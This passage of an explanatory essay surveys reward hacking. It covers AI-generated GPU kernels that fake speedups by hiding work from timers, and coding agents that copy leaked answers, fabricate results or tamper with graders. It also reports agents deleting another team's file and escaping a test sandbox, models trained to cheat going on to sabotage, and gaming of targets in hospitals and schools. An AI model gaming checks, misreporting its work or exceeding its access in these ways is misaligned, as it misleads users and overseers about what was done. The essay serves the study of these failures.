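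That last exploit, like the deletion of the target files, interfered with the answer that the test used for comparison. But a program can delete files with one command, while finding and replacing a stored answer takes several coordinated steps, which random edits would be very unlikely to produce. Novikov thinks that searches over executable code are especially prone to reward hacking, probably more than searches over restricted kinds of object. He also says that the language models of the time were very simple, and credits the mathematical results to repeated small improvements in the code. Selection may therefore have helped build the exploits too.

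Pourcel and colleagues designed ACES to generate varied programming puzzles. One language model wrote a puzzle for a requested combination of skills, such as recursion and string manipulation. A second model read the code and labelled the skills it needed, and the label determined the puzzle's place in an archive. The goal was to fill every place. In a run that began with only three puzzles, the first model wrote simple, unrelated code and put comments at the top describing the skills it was supposed to need. The second model repeated the skills listed in the comments, and most of the archive filled up. The researchers solved the problem by showing the second model only the code, without the comments.

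Dharna and colleagues describe the comments as lies, but these false comments could have been ordinary descriptions of puzzles that the first model had failed to write. It had been asked for a puzzle with those skills, and programmers often begin a file with a comment on what it is for. A model trained on a great deal of human code might write such a comment whether or not anyone was going to label the puzzle.

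Rainbow Teaming evolved prompts instead of programs. Samvelyan and colleagues wanted a varied collection of prompts that would make a language model give unsafe answers, so that developers could find its weaknesses. They used MAP-Elites, as Cully had for his six-legged robot, and scored each prompt by the probability a classifier assigned to the answer being unsafe. The search found prompts that worked, but also strange ones that made the classifier label safe answers as unsafe. These useless prompts filled the archive until the team replaced the score with a judge that compared answers.

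The classifier failed because the text was unlike anything it had been trained on, much as a learned reward model can fail under heavy optimization. Producing such text doesn't require knowing how people write, so random changes to the wording might have produced it too. The comments in ACES, by contrast, misled the labelling model because they made sense.

### GPU kernels that only seemed fast

A GPU kernel is a small program that carries out an operation such as matrix multiplication on a graphics processor. In each of KernelBench's 250 tasks, a language model tries to write a kernel that runs faster than a reference version in the machine-learning library PyTorch. The model writes in CUDA, a programming system for Nvidia's processors. The kernel has to match the reference's output, and its score is usually its speedup, the reference's running time divided by the kernel's.

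In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search, and claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times. Outside analysts could not confirm the speedups. Some kernels had bypassed the correctness check through what the company called a "memory exploit" in its testing code, according to its explanation quoted in *Hackster*'s *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

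Sakana's researchers responded with a stricter benchmark, described in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They tested kernels under more varied conditions and used language models to filter out incorrect ones. According to *Kernel Contracts* (2026), they also demonstrated kernels that passed KernelBench's checks with false speedups of 50 to 120 times. Some contained fixed outputs for particular inputs, and others relied on assumptions about the weights.

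Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, used RL to train a language model on the same benchmark, KernelBench, with speedup as the reward. A graphics processor can run several queues of work, called streams, at once, and KernelBench timed only the main one. In the first version of the training, 82 of the 250 kernels moved work to other streams. If a kernel takes 10 milliseconds and spends 9 of them on a second stream, the timer may record only 1. The measured overall speedup was 18 times, although the real computation was no faster.

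Other kernels returned a placeholder and did the calculation only when the correctness check used the result, after the timer had stopped. GitHub users discovered this exploit. The model also reduced the size of the problem it was supposed to solve, or stored earlier results and returned them for later inputs that occupied the same memory. The stored results should have been wrong for the new inputs, but a few passed because the check allowed small differences.

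Li and colleagues write that changing the prompt was not enough to stop the timing exploit. They made the timer wait for every stream and stop only once the result was finished. They also had another model inspect any kernel whose reward jumped, and limited how much a single high reward could affect training. The final system had an average speedup of 3.12 and a median of 1.42.

*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025), a second RL project on KernelBench, had more trouble with a weaker model. The project gave each correct kernel 0.3 points plus its speedup. In early experiments, a model with 7 billion parameters often copied the PyTorch reference. A copy is correct and runs at the original speed, a speedup of 1, so it scores 1.3. Some answers included a broken kernel and ran the reference when that kernel failed.

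The RL method, GRPO, made this worse because it measured each answer's score in standard deviations from the average of its group of 16 answers. If one answer copies the reference and the other 15 fail, the copy is almost four standard deviations above average, and training reinforces it strongly. But if eight answers succeed with the same score, each is only one standard deviation above average. A model that almost never writes a working kernel will therefore learn to copy.

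This does not necessarily contradict Krakovna and colleagues' prediction that better algorithms find more exploits. They were predicting intricate exploits, and copying the reference is an easy way to avoid the hard task of writing a good kernel. When Baronio and colleagues switched to a stronger model with 32 billion parameters, it found a subtler shortcut. It rewrote the simple operations in a task and left the computationally demanding ones to PyTorch. The researchers then gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's own operations.

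They also found that KernelBench sometimes gave a new kernel the same block of memory that the reference had just used for its output. The correct answer was still there, so a kernel that calculated only part of the result could pass. Running the new kernel before the reference removed the problem. This may be the flaw behind Sakana's "memory exploit", though the company's statement is too brief to confirm it.

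### What the language model adds

Many of these exploits have a counterpart among those that random edits produced.

| Effect of the exploit | Random edits | Language model with evolution | Language model with RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interfered with the reference answer | Deleted the target files | Changed the stored answer (FunSearch) | None among these cases |
| Used time that the test did not count | Slept to avoid the processor limit | None among these cases | Ran work on other streams or after the timer stopped (CUDA-L1) |
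| Passed without doing the task | Returned an empty list or deleted a feature | Returned fixed outputs (Sakana) | Copied the reference (Kevin) or reused old results (CUDA-L1) |

In each row, the evaluation did not measure something its designer had assumed, and fixing it stopped the exploit. As with Sims's creatures, a high score counted the same regardless of how the candidate achieved it.

Using a language model makes a larger range of exploits likely. GenProg could only move or delete existing statements, so it could not have written a placeholder object that delays the calculation until the correctness check. A language model can, because it can write dozens of lines that work together. Extra streams, stored results and delayed calculation are also normal ways to make software faster, so a model could propose them as honest optimizations. They would raise the score whether they saved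 time or only hid it from the timer.

Training on human code also makes a language model more likely to produce real solutions. In the model of program repair above, the outcome depends on the ratio of correct to false repairs among the candidates, and a language model can raise the number of both. After training and with the stricter checks in place, Kevin produced a correct kernel for 82% of new tasks, compared with 56% for the model it started from. GenProg, by contrast, produced a correct patch for 2 of 105 bugs.

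RL may also spread an exploit further than evolution does. An evolutionary search with a fixed language model usually treats each task separately, so it may have to rediscover a timing trick for every kernel. RL changes the weights of a single model used for all the tasks, so a trick that earns reward on one becomes more likely on the others. That could explain why nearly a third of the kernels in CUDA-L1 exploited the same flaw. But if the language model already tended to use extra streams, many kernels would have done so without any transfer between tasks.

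To settle this, researchers could run the equivalent of RSRepair. They would have the untrained model write kernels for all 250 tasks, without showing it any scores, and count how many kernels moved work to streams that the timer ignored. Li and colleagues came close to a full comparison by also running evolutionary searches with four fixed language models on the same tasks. Those searches reached average speedups of 1.18 to 1.41, but the count of 82 timing exploits covers only the RL system.

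## Language-model coding agents that cheat on tasks

CUDA-L1 and Kevin were rewarded for exploiting their timers and checks because they were still in training. A finished coding agent has fixed weights and gains nothing by passing a test, but it may still cheat. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) documented such cheating by o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, on two collections of tasks. METR found reward hacking in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on HCAST, which consists mostly of ordinary software problems, and in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on RE-Bench, a small set of open-ended AI research problems. METR suggested that the rate was higher on RE-Bench because agents there could see how the scoring worked.

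In one RE-Bench task, o3 had to make a program run faster. Instead, it found the answer that the grader had already computed and returned that, much as FunSearch's programs tampered with a stored answer. Unlike Layzell's circuits or Sims's creatures, o3 could be questioned about what it had done. METR's researchers asked it ten times whether this was what the user had wanted, and it answered no every time.

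### Rates in more recent tests

For *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Kunvar Thaman tested 13 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, including o3, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. The agents did multi-step work such as searching service logs or training a small prediction model, and their instructions did not mention cheating. Thaman left some of the grader's files where the agents could read them, as in many public tests.

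In one task, an agent had to extract certain records from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps. In one run, o3 found a file that already contained the answers and copied them in two steps. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a model and measure its accuracy. It made up plausible results and submitted an empty file in place of the model. In its written reasoning, it described this as a way to produce a valid submission in limited time.

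Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated on the standard tasks, while o3 cheated in 11.8% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%. Thaman also wrote harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits but the same opportunities to cheat. An honest solution to these typically took 23 steps instead of 12. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated in 1.8% of runs on the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 in 1.2% and R1-Zero in 22.3%.

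Thaman then moved the grader's files out of the agents' reach, checked intermediate steps and made the scoring stricter. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed. The rates for the 13 models average only 4.6%, so the 6.5% presumably includes other runs, perhaps the longer chains of tasks. The drop is large from either starting figure, but the figures count only exploits that Thaman's automatic rules could detect.

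In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) baited each of 89 command-line tasks with a folder containing the reference solution and the hidden tests, and added software that recorded any access to them. They ran five agents on every task under five sets of instructions. The table gives the share of completed runs in which the agent accessed the bait.

| Model | No warning | Told to avoid hacks | Told of a possible leak | Told not to access solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
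|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The first column may overstate cheating. A note in the folder explained what the files were for, but the part of it that Roth and colleagues print does not forbid opening them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 stated in its final report that it had read the file containing the solution, and offered to redo the task without it. The second column is closer to normal use, since a user can ask an agent not to cheat but can't name a flaw that nobody has found yet.

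Some agents found ways around even the explicit instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been warned about hacks, considered whether using the solution script would be one and decided that it was valid problem-solving. After running scripts from the forbidden folder, GLM-5.2 gamed the prohibition itself by reasoning that it covered reading the scripts, not running them.

For the other models, though, a sentence or two in the prompt made a large difference. Roth and colleagues cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 34.5% to zero with one sentence, without altering the model, the task or the test. Ofria, by contrast, could change what his organisms did only by changing which of them survived.

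The newest figures are in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026. For each of 20 models, its reward-hacking benchmark averages the share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats every variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, had a rate of 8.0%, so rates can differ greatly even between models from one developer.

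### Why the rates cannot be pooled

Averaging such figures would not give a general rate of cheating, because the studies count different things. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent has to free up space in a shared file store. One agent deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it. Gray Swan counts this as reward hacking because the agent crossed a boundary. Roth and colleagues would not have recorded it, since their software watched only the planted folder.

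The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts any attempt to do something out of scope or against the rules as cheating, even if it fails. In its cybersecurity tests, an agent must break into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters, so hacking is allowed, but only within set limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. With that many runs, the differences among the three GPT models could be due to chance.

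*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) also used cybersecurity tasks, but measured cheating as a share of successful runs. On average, the 22 models passed 41.5% of the tasks and solved 26.1% without cheating. Passes that involved cheating therefore made up 37.1% of all passes and 15.4% of all runs. Earlier audits of the same benchmark had found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and in 3.4% of successful ones; only the 3.4% is, like the 37.1%, a share of successes.

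| Study | Denominator | What counted | Rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | All runs | Six kinds of exploit, identified from logs | 0–13.9% |
| Roth and colleagues, agents told to avoid hacks | Completed runs | Access to a planted solution or test | 11.8–59.8% |
| Gray Swan | All runs, averaged over scenarios | Tampering, undermining the goal or crossing a boundary | 0.8–62.8% |
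| AISI | All runs | Attempts to break the rules or leave the task's scope | 9.1–14.1% for four models |
| Kouremetis | Successful runs | Passes that involved cheating | 37.1% on average |

The rates would not be comparable even under a single definition, because models that cheat often in one setting may rarely cheat in another. Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on two other benchmarks. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task description and a model can pass only by cheating, all four cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks. On EvilGenie, another set of programming problems, none cheated on more than 2%. GLM-5.2, which had accessed the planted files more often than the other three, cheated least on ImpossibleBench.

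Instructions can also change how often agents cheat on the same benchmark. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents problems from ImpossibleBench, told them not to tailor their code to the tests, and let them give up and explain why. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid used a different model, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference.

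### What models write about the user's intent

Judging by its answers, o3 could recognise, at least afterwards, that its behaviour did not match what the user wanted. But when AISI asked more recent models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Often they acknowledged the action but called it allowed. AISI notes that in some of these cases the model may have genuinely misunderstood the rules.

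Thaman could read the reasoning that some models wrote while they worked. In 72% of those models' cheating runs, the reasoning included an explicit justification, typically that the shortcut was efficient or practical. AISI found that models often wrote nothing about actions it classed as cheating, and that some considered whether an action would be cheating before taking it.

None of this establishes how much a model's knowledge of the user's intent affects what it does. A model questioned afterwards is judging a record of its actions, and that judgement may have played no part in choosing them. The remedy depends on whether the model knew what the user wanted. If it misread the task, a clearer instruction should help, as it did for most of the agents that Roth and colleagues tested. If it understood the task and cheated anyway, the problem is what training has inclined it to do.

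OpenAI describes a further possibility, which it calls reward-seeking, in which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it predicts the grader will reward. Such a model could behave perfectly well whenever it predicted a careful grader. The organisms in Avida responded to their test through one feature of the input, whereas a reward-seeking model could adapt to an unfamiliar grader from a description alone.

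### Cheating learned in training

The clearest comparison in Thaman's study is between two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek-V3 then learned mainly from example answers, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained directly with RL. V3 cheated in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%. The gap was at least 11 percentage points in each of the four kinds of task.

Thaman treats this as an observational comparison because everything after pretraining differed between the two models. V3's example answers may have taught it conventions of honest work that R1-Zero never learned. If so, part of the gap comes from that missing training rather than from RL. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared the same models before and after RL and found that gaming rose, which is better evidence of RL's effect.

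Models trained with RL do not always cheat often. All of today's leading models are trained with RL, and some of them rarely cheat in Gray Swan's scenarios. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's general capability and how often it attempts to cheat, and concluded that the details of training, including training for good behaviour, matter a great deal. One such detail is whether the training tasks reward cheating.

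*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes how developers could accidentally reward coding agents for cheating. To build a training task, developers often copy a public software project, reset it to a date before someone fixed a bug, and reward the agent if its fix passes the tests. But the project's version history can still contain the later fix, so an agent can earn the full reward by finding and copying it.

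Suppose that one training task in five leaks its answer in this way, and that an agent that searches for a leak always finds it if there is one. Searching then succeeds 20% of the time. Solving the task honestly works better if the agent can do so 90% of the time, but if it can do so only 5% of the time, searching succeeds four times as often. RL would therefore teach the agent to search when a task is hard, and the agent would keep doing so after training, even when no answer has leaked.

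Gui tested for such a habit with 20 tasks from three large projects, including the Linux kernel. The agents had no network access, and Gui had removed all later versions from the history. Nearly every model still looked for the answer, by trying to download the fix, searching the project's internal storage for deleted versions, or searching the rest of the computer for a newer copy. None of the eight main models did this on two easy tasks, correcting an email address and adding a file-type label. On one hard task, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be stored somewhere in the project.

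Gui argues that this is a shortcut learned in leaky training environments. The results fit that explanation. All the models used the same tools and instructions, so the differences between them must come from the models. But Gui did not test the explanation by training a model with and without leaks. People stuck on a bug, especially a hard one, also look for an existing fix, and a language model could have learned this from their writing. Some of the flagged actions, such as listing installed software, also have innocent uses. Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui tested separately, had only one flagged action, which Gui considers ordinary engineering.

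The studies also differ on when agents start to look for a shortcut. Gui's agents typically began with honest work and searched for the answer after they got stuck. In the runs that Roth and colleagues analysed, half of the agents that accessed the bait did so within the first quarter of the run, probably because the planted folder was in plain sight, while Gui's agents had to search for the answer.

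An agent that cannot finish a task honestly may go much further. AISI once gave a model a cybersecurity task that a configuration mistake had made impossible. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems, and set off a security alert. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

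Anthropic has since added a deliberately misconfigured task with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests. In the same account of its own models' security incidents, it says it has renewed efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misbehaviour, and that reducing reward hacking in RL gets harder as models advance. Anthropic evidently thinks these environments contribute to the problem, but it gives no measurement of how much.

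Training can also change a model's tendency to cheat without rewarding cheating. In preliminary work at Anthropic (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*), Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on texts that discussed whether Claude tends to reward hack but contained no examples of it. This training increased or decreased the models' cheating, depending on what the texts claimed. An evolutionary algorithm cannot learn to exploit a task in a comparable way, because it can act only on candidates it has produced and scored.

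### Spread from one agent to another

Vaid's 17 experiments, with 20,111 agent sessions, show that fixed models can also start cheating because of what they read during a task. Each agent had a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer. The agent could honestly submit correct code and fail that test, or report the fault. It cheated if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer, which the instructions forbade.

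Some agents worked in teams that shared a record of one another's code, with each submission marked as accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of these agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling the teams that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents who worked alone but were given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who worked in teams with an empty record and without the sentence. Nobody had shown the agents how to cheat, but their cheating depended heavily on how the instructions described success.

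Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. Vaid considers two explanations. Agents may treat the accepted label as permission, or the record may simply show them a method that passes.

The recorded acceptance and the code itself both seem to lead agents to copy a cheat. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, but left the code in the record unchanged, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

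Warnings from honest teammates worked best before a cheat had been accepted. Among agents that received a warning, 20% cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record marked it as accepted. In teams where one member's cheat had no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they received no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated in every round. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%.

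An agent that had seen an accepted cheat was also more likely to cheat on a new problem later in the same conversation (70% compared with 32%). But when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect seems to have come from the conversation. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated on it.

About 80% of the sessions used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The other OpenAI models and two open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of its runs. However, Vaid notes that *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

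Unlike evolved programs, Vaid's agents left no copies and had no reward to gain, and many adopted a cheat that the record marked as rejected. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so these agents took the idea from the record but did not copy the program. Something similar could happen in an evolutionary search that shows a language model earlier programs, but the search would still discard ideas that scored badly.

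### From cheating to other misbehaviour

Training a model to cheat on tests can make it more likely to commit sabotage, which is a more serious offence. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They told a model about ways to cheat, either in extra training documents or in the prompt, then trained it with RL on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating.

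At about the time the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to getting code to pass. It cooperated with malicious requests and sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. Further training on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved as an agent.

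The researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and selected vulnerable tasks, so the study does not show how often this happens in normal training. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor and colleagues (2025) also found that some models trained on examples of low-stakes cheating went on to unrelated harmful behaviour. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

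MacDiarmid and colleagues weakened the link between cheating and other misbehaviour by telling the model, in the prompt for some training runs, that exploiting the grader was acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to cheat almost every time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. They attribute this to human writing, which associates cheating with other kinds of bad conduct. On their account, a model that learns to cheat against its instructions also becomes more like a character who would behave badly in other ways. Permission weakens this effect because the same actions no longer imply a bad character.

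Permission had a different effect in Vaid's experiments, where agents cheated more when the record seemed to allow it. Those agents had finished training, so permission affected what they did in that conversation, whereas in Anthropic's experiment it affected what the model learned about itself from actions that RL would reinforce anyway.

The evolutionary cases show no similar effect. There is no report that creatures that evolved to fall over became more likely to exploit errors in the collision code, although a single mutation can change several traits at once. Sims also could not have changed the outcome by telling the creatures that falling was allowed. In Anthropic's experiment, a change in wording accounted for most of the difference in how the model behaved elsewhere, while the reward and the cheating stayed nearly the same.

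## Hospitals and schools that met targets without meeting their purpose

People are also judged by scores, and unlike Sims's creatures, they usually know what a score is for. Institutions are therefore a useful test of the view that gaming results from pressure on an imperfect score, whatever the optimizer. If that view is right, gaming should occur even among managers and teachers who understand the purpose of their work and mostly share it, and it should become more common as the pressure rises.

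The economist Charles Goodhart stated an early version of this idea in 1975, in work on British monetary policy. He wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it for ...". Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, quote this from his 1984 book and explain that people change their behaviour once they know their data will be used to control them. The better-known wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Marilyn Strathern's 1997 critique of auditing in British universities.

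Campbell's law, from *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976), states that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt the indicator, and the more likely the indicator is to distort the process it is meant to monitor. A hospital that misreports its waiting times makes the figures less accurate, while one that cancels operations to shorten its emergency department queue changes the care that patients get.

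### Waiting-time targets in England

In 2001 the British government began publishing annual star ratings for the trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, ambulances and other services in England's National Health Service. Each rating condensed about 50 kinds of measure into one score, and a small set of key targets mattered most. Under this system, which Bevan and Hood call "targets and terror", managers of poorly rated trusts risked public shaming and dismissal.

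| Target | Reported improvement | Documented gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Patients spend no more than four hours in the emergency department | Longer stays fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004 | Hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations for the period of measurement, or kept patients waiting in ambulances outside |
| Ambulances reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes | Some trusts managed only 40% in 1999–2000; the worst reached nearly 70% by the end of 2002–03 | A third of trusts "corrected" response times to under eight minutes |
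| Nobody waits more than 12 months for a planned admission | Almost nobody did by March 2003 | Three of 41 trusts deliberately misreported their waiting lists |

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no star ratings and no comparable sanctions, so Bevan and Hood treat them as a natural experiment. In March 2003, 10% of patients on waiting lists for a planned admission in Scotland had waited more than a year, as had 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Waits in those countries had not generally improved, while England's had fallen sharply.

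Some of England's improvement was probably real, because an independent patient survey also showed a rise, though its figures were about 20 points lower than the official ones. According to official figures, 139 of the 158 acute hospital trusts dealt with 90% of emergency patients within four hours in 2002/03, but only 69% of patients in the survey reported a stay that short. Two years later, the official figure was 96% and the survey figure was 77%.

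The ambulance records contain the clearest evidence of gaming. A graph of accurately recorded response times should slope down gently past the eight-minute mark. In some trusts it had a spike at eight minutes instead, which strongly suggests that staff had changed times of between eight and nine minutes to bring them under the limit. If a trust reaches 68% of emergencies in time and another 9% within the following minute, changing the records raises its reported figure to 77% without any patient getting help sooner.

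There were also strong allegations that some trusts had moved ambulance depots from the countryside into towns. Suppose a trust gets 80 emergency calls from towns and 20 from villages, and reaches 64 of the town calls and 8 of the village calls in time, or 72% overall. If moving the depots raises the town figure to 74 and lowers the village figure to 2, the total rises to 76% and the trust meets the target. It also reaches four more patients in time, so whether this is gaming depends on what the government wanted for the villages.

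One major hospital met the target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. As a result, 25 patients lost their sight over two years, and Bevan and Hood think the true number was probably higher.

In the studies Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations gamed their targets. But nobody audited the figures systematically, and most of the evidence came from separate inquiries, surveys and anecdotes. Bevan and Hood suspect that central government preferred not to look because it also wanted to report good results. They conclude that reported performance improved dramatically, but that nobody knows how much of the improvement was genuine or how much unmeasured care got worse as a result.

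### Altered answers in Chicago schools

In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) searched the test records of Chicago's public elementary schools for signs that teachers or administrators had altered pupils' answers. Critics of high-stakes testing had worried that teachers would neglect untested subjects, but Levitt says in Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve* that neither side of that debate had raised the possibility of outright cheating.

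The detection method combined unexpected swings in a class's scores with suspicious patterns in its answers. Patterns are informative because some are very unlikely to arise by chance. If 20 pupils work independently and each has a 40% chance of answering each of six hard questions correctly, a given pupil will get all six right about 0.4% of the time. The chance that eight or more pupils do so is far below one in a trillion.

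An honest teacher who had just covered those topics could produce the same pattern, so the swings in scores help distinguish teaching from cheating. Pupils who have learned something should still know most of it the following year, whereas points that a teacher added by altering answer sheets will disappear. Requiring both signs also reduces false alarms. If 5% of honest classes showed each sign by chance, and the two were unrelated, only one honest class in 400 would show both.

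Jacob and Levitt estimate that serious cheating took place in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year. A teacher who changed only two or three answers would probably have escaped detection. NBER's summary of their research, *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, gives a range of 3–5%.

In spring 2002 the school system retested more than 100 classrooms under close supervision, which gave Jacob and Levitt a chance to check their method. They report in *Catching Cheating Teachers* that scores fell sharply in the classrooms the method had flagged as likely cheaters. Randomly chosen classrooms kept their earlier gains, as did classrooms with large gains but no suspicious answers. This last group is the most important comparison. An unusually high score may be partly luck and drop on a second test, but that should have lowered this group's scores too.

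The result is a rate because its denominator includes the classrooms where the method found no cheating. Sims's outtakes and the boat in the lagoon are individual examples, so they can't show how often gaming occurs. The rate also limits the claims that the general view can support. All of these teachers worked with an imperfect score, yet the method found no serious cheating in about 95% of classrooms. Some of those teachers may have narrowed their lessons to what the test covered, which this method would not detect.

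Jacob and Levitt also found that cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. They warn especially about bright-line rules, which attach a consequence to a single cut-off. If a school is penalized when fewer than 20 of its 100 pupils pass, altering one pupil's answers could spare it the penalty when 19 have passed, but would achieve almost nothing when 50 have. The ambulance target had two such cut-offs, at eight minutes and 75%.

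This is the best institutional evidence for the general view. The same kind of tampering was possible throughout, but the amount of cheating varied with the consequences attached to the test scores.

### One account for institutions, brains, animals and AI

In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) argue that cases like these share one mechanism with addiction, animal courtship and failures in AI. They call it proxy failure. In their opening example, French colonial officials in Hanoi in 1902 paid residents for rat tails to reduce the number of rats. People soon began cutting off the tails and releasing the rats, or breeding rats for the reward.

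In this account, a regulator has a goal it can't observe or reward directly, so it rewards or selects agents according to a proxy. In the English emergency departments, the regulator was the government, the goal was prompt care, the agents were the hospitals, and the proxy was the share of patients dealt with within four hours. Pressure towards failure arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and they can raise it in ways that don't serve the goal equally well.

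Neither condition requires an agent with a mind. To explain addiction, John and colleagues treat competing patterns in the brain as the agents and the dopamine signal as the proxy for value. A drug raises the signal directly, so the brain comes to overvalue whatever leads to the drug. They also mention 18 newborn opossums observed racing for 13 teats. If the race is the mother's way of selecting healthy young, a weaker newborn with unusually strong forearms can still win.

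Measures used as targets tend to fail, but failure isn't inevitable. A company may go bankrupt if its sales measure stops tracking its profits, so competition limits how far the two can diverge. Public bodies often face no such limit. Economic models also suggest that the best contract attaches weaker rewards to a measure that employees can distort, which reduces their incentive to distort it. According to these models, this is why so many firms pay fixed wages.

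### Objections to a common mechanism

In one of the 20 commentaries printed with the paper, Jonathan Bartlett objects that it equates a person's choice of an action with natural selection among traits, when the two are "fundamentally different". A person can choose something for its future result, whereas natural selection can favour only what already works.

Soviet planners based each factory's target on its output the previous year, so a manager who did too well could expect a harder target. Bevan and Hood quote a saying that a wise director fulfilled 105% of the plan but never 125%. Such a director gave up some output this year to make the next year's target easier. Sims's algorithm kept the fastest creatures in every round, so it would have discarded a creature that moved more slowly than it could.

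In their reply, John and colleagues accept that choice and natural selection differ fundamentally, and claim only a "functional equivalence", in that both amplify whatever raises the proxy. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that the pressure exists in both, but it leaves out much of what a forecaster would want to know, because two processes under the same pressure can find quite different exploits, and perhaps only choice responds to an explanation of what the score is for.

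Bruce Burns attributes the problem to conflicting goals. People constantly rely on mental shortcuts, such as judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. These shortcuts are also proxies, and they sometimes mislead, but they don't get worse with use. Burns suggests that this is because a person's memory has no aims that conflict with the person's own. Rat tails might have worked reasonably well as a measure in Hanoi if residents had cared as much as officials about reducing the number of rats.

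The reply supports shared goals as a remedy but excludes mental shortcuts from the theory, which deals with numerical proxies. The evolutionary cases provide a stronger answer. Sims's creatures had no goals that could conflict with his, yet selection for speed still produced bodies that fell over. Gaming therefore does not require conflicting goals, though such conflict may explain most of the gaming in hospitals and schools.

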